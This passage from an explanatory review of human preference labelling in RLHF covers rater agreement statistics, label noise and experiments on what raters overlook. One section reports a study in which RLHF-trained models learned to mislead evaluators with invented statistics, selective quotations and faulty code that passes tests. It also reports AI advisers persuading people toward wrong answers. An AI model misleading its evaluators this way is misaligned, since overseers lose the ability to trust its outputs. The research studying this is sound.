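| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | The same, from HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa of 0.389 |

A weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. In the version used here, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement, so these values are not comparable with ordinary kappa values.

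Agreement figures also depend on how much the developer has cleaned the data. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for the first ratings of helpfulness, which rose to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got 0.389 for preferences when they included ratings that the published dataset leaves out. A figure as high as 0.890 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated from raters' first ratings or from those kept after review.

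How consistent raters appear also depends on the baseline for chance agreement. *SocialArena* describes its raters as highly consistent because all three agreed in 39.2% of cases, compared with 6.25% for random guesses. The 6.25% figure assumes that guessers use all four labels equally often, and on that assumption kappa would be about 0.42. If raters instead used two of the labels 45% of the time each and the others 5% each, chance agreement between two raters would be 41% and kappa only about 0.27.

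Developers can raise agreement by training raters together. Raters for *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for AI-generated video, judged 200 practice pairs, discussed their disagreements and repeated the exercise until agreement stopped changing. This clears up misunderstandings of the instructions, but it can also teach raters to suppress real differences in judgement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a study of television violence. Its coders agreed with one another, but the researchers had concentrated so hard on agreement that they ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

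### Estimating accuracy without answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. The method guesses the correct label for each item from the raters' votes, counts how often each rater departs from those guesses, uses these error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the process until the estimates settle (*DAiSEE*, 2016).

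In the simplest version, each rater has a single accuracy, a. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if they are equally accurate and err independently, their rate of agreement is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If each pair of three such raters agrees 68% of the time, each rater's accuracy, a, must be 0.8 or 0.2. Assuming they are right more often than wrong, a is 0.8.

The raters don't have to be equally good. If s₁₂ is the agreement between raters 1 and 2, and so on, then

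$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2s_{12}-1)(2s_{13}-1)}{2s_{23}-1}$$

If raters A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, this implies that A is 90% accurate, B 80% and C 70%. Two raters wouldn't be enough to work out each one's accuracy. If they agreed 68% of the time, both could be 80% accurate, or one could be perfect and the other 68% accurate.

The method then uses these accuracies to settle disagreements. If the most accurate rater picks A and the other two pick B, her vote favours A by odds of 9 to 1. The other two votes favour B by 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, which multiply to about 9.3 to 1, so B narrowly wins.

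All of this depends on raters making their mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the method's key assumption and describes the model as simplified but very useful in practice.

### When raters share a mistake

Suppose that 20% of the items fool all three raters, as a confident but wrong answer about a drug dose might. On the rest, each rater is 90% accurate and errs independently. The raters agree on every item that fools them and on 82% of the others:

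$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.82 = 0.856$$

From the 85.6% agreement, the method estimates that each rater is about 92% accurate. Their actual accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. These raters are less accurate than the three independent ones, but they look better because their kappa is 0.71 instead of 0.36. When all three choose the same answer, the method estimates a 99.9% chance that it is right, but only 74% of these answers are right.

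Adding more raters who are misled by the same items doesn't solve the problem. The developer would notice that raters agree almost completely on some items, but she would probably think those items were easy.

The same problem affects tests of a trained model. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, describe human labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect model would match 90% of them. A model that is only 80% accurate could also match 90%, if it repeats all of the raters' mistakes and makes an equal number of its own. Resnick and colleagues conclude that majority votes, high kappas and the Dawid–Skene method provide only a proxy for the truth. This especially matters for reward models, which learn from raters' choices and so are likely to repeat their mistakes.

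The method can also underestimate the reliability of people who are not mistaken. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two datasets in which many people had rated whether chatbot conversations were safe. The method assumes that each conversation has one true label, so it treated legitimate minority opinions as signs of incompetence and leaned too strongly towards "unsafe".

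### Paying raters to be honest

Peer prediction rewards raters for honest judgements when nobody can check them. In a simple version, a rater earns a point if her choice matches another rater's on the same pair of answers, and loses a point if it matches another rater's choice on an unrelated pair. A rater who always picks the left answer gains nothing on average, because she matches equally often in both cases. If raters choose each option equally often, the three independent raters in the example above would each earn an average of 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 points per question.

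In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed payments of this kind for comparisons, including those used in RLHF. Each rater only has to compare one pair. Chen and colleagues assume that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly. They prove that each rater then earns the most by answering honestly, provided the others do too. Raters also earn more when everyone is honest than in any other stable arrangement in which everyone uses the same strategy.

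This guarantee applies to average payments, but a rater may care about something else, such as reaching the score needed for a bonus. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for payment methods that give raters a better chance of reaching any given score if they answer honestly. They found that no existing method does this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

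Unlike kappa and Dawid–Skene, peer prediction gives a careless or dishonest rater a reason to change. It doesn't help when raters share a mistake. The three raters who are fooled by the same items would earn 0.856 − 0.5, or about 0.36 points per question. A rater who joined them and got every answer right would match each of the others only 72% of the time and earn 0.22, so she would earn more by making their mistake. Answering honestly can still earn her the most if she believes what they believe, but once she has read the package leaflet, she has a reason not to give the answers it supports.

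### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, and some comes from people's choices varying from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated only 68.0% of their own choices after three days, so even two raters with exactly the same tastes would sometimes disagree. The remaining disagreement may come from raters interpreting the task differently or holding different values.

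In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasonable uses of a rater's judgement from arbitrary ones. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had the language model GPT-4o decide which of two answers followed each principle better. In some pairs, at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, which they call a consensus. In others, the principles conflict. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring users to experts. In the rest, no principle favours either answer, so the rater has no guidance.

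The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs in two safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. In these cases raters can disagree because they weigh the principles differently. But raters also made choices that Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary, going against a consensus among the principles 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in Peking University's.

That seems too harsh. A single principle can create a consensus if the other 20 are neutral, and the rater may have cared about something that wasn't on the list. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's judgements are also open to dispute. Those of two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, differed from its consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases in Anthropic's data.

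Reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data went against the consensus about 22% of the time. Random slips by raters should largely average out in training, so the raters' departures from the consensus probably follow some pattern that the models learned. Weak reward models could also explain part of the 22%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement more directly. They selected pairs on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

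| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). In one answer the AI introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Raters who disagree about which answer is better may just have understood the task differently. Disagreement about an answer that lists acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet is more likely to reflect different values.

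Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes from the answers without interviewing the raters. When three of the researchers classified the same examples, their agreement was only about 0.59 (kappa). The figures for mistakes in the answers are also a poor measure of rater error, because a rater may miss a false claim in an answer that also differs in length, and preferring a longer answer can itself be a bias by the rater's own standard.

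In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), however, a language model classified the reasons that raters had written for their choices, and only 5.9% mentioned style. But this category didn't include length, which the researchers counted separately. The raters had also been told to focus on substance, and people can respond to style without mentioning it.

### What a majority vote discards

Many developers combine several raters' choices into a single label by majority vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this changes the voting rule that training applies, as well as removing noise.

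Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 5% rank them C, B, A. Answer A wins a majority against each of the others, so training on majority votes puts it first. But 45% of people rank A last, while nobody ranks B last. If a developer instead trains an ideal Bradley–Terry model on all the individual judgements, with every pair compared equally often, B comes first because it wins 70% of its comparisons, against 55% for A. Neither rule is simply correct, since majority voting favours an answer that narrowly wins each comparison and using all the judgements favours a compromise.

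Resnick and colleagues find a similar problem in testing. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a set offensive. A model that labels every comment offensive agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It agrees with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time on average, and with that of a very large panel almost 100% of the time. They recommend scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the results, which measures how often it agrees with a randomly chosen person.

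This advice applies when there is no objective answer, or when there is one but mistakes on obvious cases matter more. If an objective answer exists and every mistake is equally serious, as a missed tumour is to the patient, Resnick and colleagues recommend testing against that answer, such as a biopsy finding. They prove that without an objective answer, no fixed number of raters guarantees the right result. A panel of three can rank two models in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly.

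### When to drop a disputed item

Low agreement is a good reason to drop an item if the question has a right answer, the developer can't look it up, and raters err independently. With the three independent raters who are each 80% accurate, the majority is right 90% of the time. If the developer keeps only the items on which all three agree, 98% of the remaining labels are right. With the three raters who are fooled by the same items, the same filter reduces accuracy from 78% to 74%, because it removes some of the items that are merely difficult and keeps every item that fools all three.

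An unclear request can also justify dropping an item, because the raters may have interpreted it differently. Rewriting the request and asking the raters again would allow the item to be kept. But real users also write unclear requests, and an assistant that never trains on them won't learn when to ask what someone means.

If raters understand the request and know the relevant facts but still disagree about length, tone or what an assistant should refuse, dropping the item removes a real dispute. The assistant will still face such requests, and the reward model will still score its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models were no better than chance at recognising disputed pairs, even when trained on every rater's choice. The models scored one answer clearly higher than the other, much as they did when raters agreed.

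One alternative is to keep the proportion of raters who chose each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with "soft labels", so if 70% of raters choose A, the reward model learns from the 70% rather than from a win for A. The data then records the disagreement, but the assistant may still learn to give A almost every time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict how widely opinions of an answer vary, so that developers can treat disputed cases separately. Given one disputed pair of answers and one on which raters agreed, these models identified the disputed pair 58–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions are too unreliable to be the only basis for dropping items.

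Developers may have better reasons to remove disputed prompts from a test than from training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. In 21 of them, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured complying every time. Dropping these prompts stops the benchmark from penalising a policy that some raters support, but developers should then say that the score covers only questions on which people tend to agree.

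When raters split between A and B on the dose question, a developer should first find out what they disagree about. If they disagree about the maximum dose, she should look it up, whether the split is 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. If they all know the correct dose but disagree about whether B's advice on liver disease is worth the extra words, she should keep the split, unless the raters are there only to apply her own policy.

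## Experiments on what raters overlook and what helps them

Raters who share a mistake can agree perfectly, so researchers have to compare their judgements with something more dependable, such as a known answer or a slower, more careful check. Experiments that do this show which mistakes raters tend to miss, whether evidence, advice or practice helps, and whether the help causes new mistakes.

### False claims in a confident tone

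*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual mistakes affect a rater's overall score. The study used 900 texts, mostly by four language models, including news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. One group of online raters marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false claims, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

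The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False claims and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on these scores would learn to penalise refusals more than false claims. Raters may care about accuracy and still have missed the false claims, because checking a fact takes far more work than spotting a refusal.

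A second experiment, with 1,500 texts, tested whether tone affects what raters notice. The researchers told the models to answer cautiously, to answer authoritatively, or gave no instruction about style. Raters marked the errors, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of texts in which each found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Raters | Researchers |
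|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, although those texts contained the most. The cautious texts may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only 300 texts, which varied in language complexity as well as across five styles, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly six texts against 14. They were also checking their own hypothesis. But the gap between their counts and the raters' is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

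Raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of texts and typically made just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both texts for seven kinds of error.

Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although an answer about the wrong subject can still be true. A bad general impression of the answers seems to have affected how raters judged their factuality.

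Raters who had just marked a text's errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Asking about errors first may therefore be an easy way to give errors more weight in the overall score. However, some of the closer match could come from raters staying consistent with their own marks, and the method can't help with errors they never spot.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

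If raters miss certain mistakes, training a model to win their approval may produce more of those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, ten students who were experienced programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

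For the reading task, the researchers trained the model using reward models that had learned from human judgements. They had too few human judgements of programs to do the same for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. In a pilot, the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, and this reward matched the students' verdicts about as well as those verdicts matched each other.

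Training raised people's approval of the models' answers by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task with one reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. In one version of the reading task, people's overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

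The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

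The models in this study were small and are now out of date, but newer ones can also talk people out of correct answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, a single AI adviser, GPT-4o, argued for the side the researchers assigned it. People resisted bad advice more often than good advice, but when they began with the right answer and the adviser opposed it, they ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of 140 sessions. When they began with the wrong answer and the adviser opposed it, they switched in 74.7% of 83 sessions.

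In the newer experiment, Rahman and colleagues told their adviser to persuade, whereas Wen and colleagues' models became more persuasive without being told to. Rahman and colleagues also didn't compare a model before and after RLHF, so their results can't show whether training on approval makes current assistants more misleading.

Agents that write code give people more to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studies 71 cases in which an agent's work contained a silent defect, such as faulty logic for refunds. The person supervising the agent did not always catch the defect, even when there was evidence that revealed it.

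### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters can also be mistaken about the system they are helping to train. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A video shows the car driving the cliff road perfectly. Of two raters who both want the car to arrive quickly and safely, one who expects it always to drive that well may prefer this video, while one who expects it to swerve occasionally may prefer the longer road.

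Their preference model is the version of the Bradley–Terry formula that includes a number for the rater's rationality, but it gives each video this score, S:

$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here A is the advantage of taking action a in situation s. It measures how much better the rater expects things to go than if the car did what it usually does there, assuming it then drives as well as she believes it can. The number γ gives later steps less weight.

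Suppose a risky move gains 10 points if the agent handles the next step well and loses 10 if it doesn't, while a safe move scores 0. A rater who thinks the agent will succeed 90% of the time values the risky move at 8 points, so she prefers it. If the trained agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the move is worth −4, and her preference has taught the agent to take a bad risk. A rater who underestimates the agent can teach it to be too cautious.

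Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's ideal belief as the one that would lead her to give the preferences that train the best agent. In a simplified setting, they prove that if her estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1−γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is ten times δ. The proof assumes that she never chooses at random, each clip shows a single step, and training satisfies all of her preferences.

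They then simulated an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, a simulated rater who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who expected no random moves. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, the rater who expected no random moves produced a higher average return, 3.1 compared with 1.5 for the rater who knew the true rate. An accurate belief about an agent's reliability is not always the most useful one for training.

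To test whether beliefs affect real preferences, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. Participants who saw it crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who saw it drive well (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Those who watched neither video did not differ significantly from either group.

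The analysis covered only 138 of the participants, 46 in each group, and only the answers they were extremely confident in. If the videos affected people's confidence, this filter could have created or exaggerated the difference. The crash video may also have made participants think about safety in general, without changing what they believed about this car. However, their written comments suggest that their opinion of its driving fell.

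A rater can't easily work out the ideal belief, because it concerns an agent that doesn't exist until training has finished. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that developers, who know more about the agent's likely limits, describe those limits to raters and keep showing them examples of the latest version's behaviour. This can correct raters' false beliefs or create new ones. If a developer shows only flawless driving, raters will probably prefer bolder driving, even if the car can't do it safely.

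The same may apply to text, although this experiment didn't test it. A rater might disregard B's warning about liver disease if she trusts the assistant to ask about a user's health when it matters. A developer who knows the assistant rarely asks should tell her so, or instruct her to judge each answer as if the user will see nothing else.

### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

A rater who lacks a fact could use an AI system to find it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of such a system's output help raters. Their raters judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Without AI help, individual raters were right on 75.1% of 1,918 sentences, and an AI fact-checker that could search the web was right on 87.7%.

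The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so people could potentially improve on its accuracy. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, received different combinations of help from the AI, which could include search results, quotations from relevant web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). None of the other eight kinds of help, including search results without the quotations, produced a statistically significant improvement. With nine comparisons against working alone, one could look significant by chance, but a follow-up with more ratings gave a similar accuracy of 75.1%.

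When the AI was right, raters did best if they saw its reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations. They got 84–86% of those sentences right, compared with 79.3% for raters who saw only the quotations and 71.3% for people working alone. But when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people working alone. Raters who saw only the quotations didn't have this problem, scoring 64.0% against 61.5% for people working alone. Raters relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdict even though the screen had warned them that the AI might be misleading.

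In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy overall. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

Practice also makes one of the main results harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and settled the rest by a majority vote of human raters. This method reached 89.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who later received the quotations. But unaided raters reached 90.3% in the final round, so up to half of the two-point gain might have come from experience. The labels treated as correct came from high-quality human raters, who may have shared some of the participants' mistakes.

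AI-written critiques carry risks similar to those of AI-written reasoning and verdicts, because they also tell the rater what to think. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for mistakes in AI-written code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. A critic that reports more real faults may also report more false ones. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had tested few such aids on the subtle, misleading errors that raters most need help with.

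### One adviser or two

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's false claims. Rahman and colleagues compared this with the single adviser that argued for an assigned side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific topics. Across five experiments, they collected decisions from 507 people, chosen so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

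| Study | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies but a single adviser didn't, although the adviser argued for the correct side about half the time. Among those with mainstream views on COVID-19, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. People with sceptical views also improved after debate, but their advantage over those who heard one adviser was not statistically significant.

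Much of the improvement in the newer study came from moving people from below chance (50%) to only slightly above it. The percentages imply groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser. In groups that small, the difference between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be random variation.

Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a one-round debate on the difficult sentences. Their AI was less accurate than the raters on those sentences, which may explain the result. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer. A developer can therefore expect more from a debate about the maximum dose, if the debaters can identify it correctly, than from one about a question they are also likely to get wrong.

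People also remained overconfident after debate, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. The score is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. It was 0.335 after a single adviser, worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debate, only slightly better.

Confidence can still help rank judgements. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people were right 61.3% of the time after debate, and 75.0% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But filtering at that level would keep only 27.6% of the judgements.

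When several people's answers were combined by a confidence-weighted vote, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with one another didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. AI judges weren't a dependable substitute for people. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

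### More time and more skill

Reference material does little to help raters who don't have time to read it. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes and a passage that contained the answer, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people well over ten minutes to read. Other people had supplied the correct answers without a time limit, so careful readers could find them.

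Extra time might therefore help, but the experiment didn't vary the time limit. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, but still made more mistakes. A few more seconds of the same checking can't expose a program that passes the kind of tests people usually write.

The evidence for using experts is also indirect. In texts produced without instructions about style, Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors as their raters did. But these researchers were careful readers, not specialists in each subject, so the difference may be due as much to care, motivation and time as to expertise. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant skills and were still misled, and even the practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often disagreed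 with the intended ranking in individual comparisons.

There is better evidence that practice on the task itself helps. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with experience, and people in *Looks Fine to Me* checked the agents' work better in the second round than in the first. A developer can't tell from either result whether to pay for a doctor to judge the dose question. To find out, she would have to give doctors and ordinary raters the same answers, time and reference material, and check both groups' judgements against the package leaflet.

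### Mistakes a rater can't notice

Developers might ask raters to explain their choices in order to catch mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if the recorded choice was wrong. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each decision. Four times per person, the page after the choice presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected.

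Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which mistakenly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". In some other cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice but didn't object to the swap.

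The experiment was small, and it partly tested memory because the page did not show the two answers together. Ordinary data collection doesn't swap people's answers, and the original choices were still on record, so the experiment doesn't establish Wu's claim that such failures corrupt training data. The result does make written reasons a weak check on a judgement. If a rater accidentally clicks on A in the dose question, and the developer then shows her only A and asks why she chose it, she may well invent a reason. Showing her both answers again, without marking her earlier choice, would give her a better chance to correct the mistake.

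Developers can most easily correct a rater's mistake while she is judging if they can show her something that reveals it. A quotation from the leaflet can correct her belief about the maximum dose, and an opposing argument can expose what a single adviser left out. Nothing alerts her when A's confident tone makes its figure seem more accurate, when a faulty program passes every test she thinks of, or when an AI assistant that is usually right gives her a wrong verdict. Asking her to be careful won't reliably reveal these mistakes, so developers have to look for them by changing an answer's tone while keeping its facts the same, and by including questions whose answers someone has already checked.

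## Training experiments with filtered and corrected labels

Developers often have large sets of labels, each recording a rater's choice between two answers, but can no longer question the raters. They therefore have to look for bad labels in the data itself. They can test a rule for dropping or changing labels by training one model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then comparing the two models. In most of these experiments, a separate AI model makes the comparison, so its mistakes can also affect the results.

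### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Some researchers have deliberately corrupted labels to learn how much harm wrong ones do. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries and chat replies, and the researchers labelled each pair by those scores, deliberately making between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They then trained the smaller model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to the comparisons without building a separate reward model. They used the large reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the untrained one.

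With fewer than 30% of labels wrong, adding another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong, but did slight harm at 50%, when the labels carry no information. The flipped-label formula may explain why the damage speeds up. Going from 10% to 20% wrong multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1.8, while going from 40% to 45% multiplies it by four.

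Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labelling error. They flipped labels at random, flipped them more often when two answers had similar scores, or added random error to each score before comparing them. All three did about the same damage at the same overall error rate, and they conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But none of these errors consistently favors one kind of answer, so the experiment didn't test systematic errors such as a preference for confident answers.

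Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested reward models instead of assistants. They flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy, and the worst kept 78.9%. Because guessing is right half the time, a model that keeps most of its best accuracy may still be only slightly better than chance. For example, 78.9% of a best accuracy of 70% is about 55%.

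Flipping labels also moved the reward models' predicted probabilities towards 50%, but usually not past it, so the models still ranked most pairs correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how much the score gaps shrink, but training an assistant depends on their size as well as their direction. This may be why Gao and colleagues found more damage than Shen and colleagues, although the two studies also used different models and data.

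Real datasets contain many doubtful labels even without added errors. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowd workers' choices disagree with reference labels on one benchmark. If those were all random mistakes, removing some would bring only a modest gain. The gain could be larger if the mistakes consistently favor one kind of response, but such mistakes are harder to find.

### Dropping disputed pairs

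The simplest rule drops pairs on which raters disagree. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option to score 0. The researchers took the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the pair if these spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. For example, a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three closest scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. The researchers also averaged the three scores, rounded the result to a whole number, and dropped the 22% of pairs whose rounded average was 0, such as a pair scored −1, −1 and 1.

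Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. But filtering out disagreement raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right. Suppose five raters judge the dose question. Three believe A's wrong figure and score the pair −2, while two have read the package leaflet and score it 2 and 3. The rule keeps the three matching scores, discards the two correct ones and records a clear win for A.

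The paper's main experiments all use the filtered data, so they don't show whether filtering helped. They compare ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If g is the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, the two losses that use m are

$$\text{margin: } -\log \sigma(g - m) \qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } -m \log \sigma(g)$$

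The margin version, which comes from earlier work on Meta's Llama 2, trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled version, which the paper introduces, counts a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, the models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both reached 91.5%, and the model trained with the scaled loss reached 92.7%.

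The strength records how much better the chosen answer seemed, but not whether anyone preferred the other one. Since raters couldn't score 0, a pair survives both steps of the filter only if its three closest scores all favour the same answer. To keep a dispute in the data, a developer can use soft labels, which record the split between raters. If 70% of raters choose A, the loss for that pair becomes

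$$-0.7 \log \sigma(g) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-g)$$

where g is now A's score minus B's. This loss is smallest at a gap of 0.85. If the developer instead records a majority win for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training has no reason to stop at 0.85. Keeping the split preserves the raters' doubt, but it also preserves the votes of anyone who clicked the wrong button or didn't know the dose.

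### Finding wrong labels with reward models

Filtering by disagreement requires several raters per pair. When a dataset records only one choice per pair, developers can check whether reward models also score the chosen answer higher. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a way to do this without outside data. Researchers train ten reward models on the same judgements in different random orders. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and average this gap across the models. If the average is negative, the models tend to score the rejected answer higher even though they trained on the label. The method relies on most labels being right, so that the models learn the general pattern and don't fully fit the exceptions. On held-out data, GPT-4's choice matched the human choice more often when the average gap was larger.

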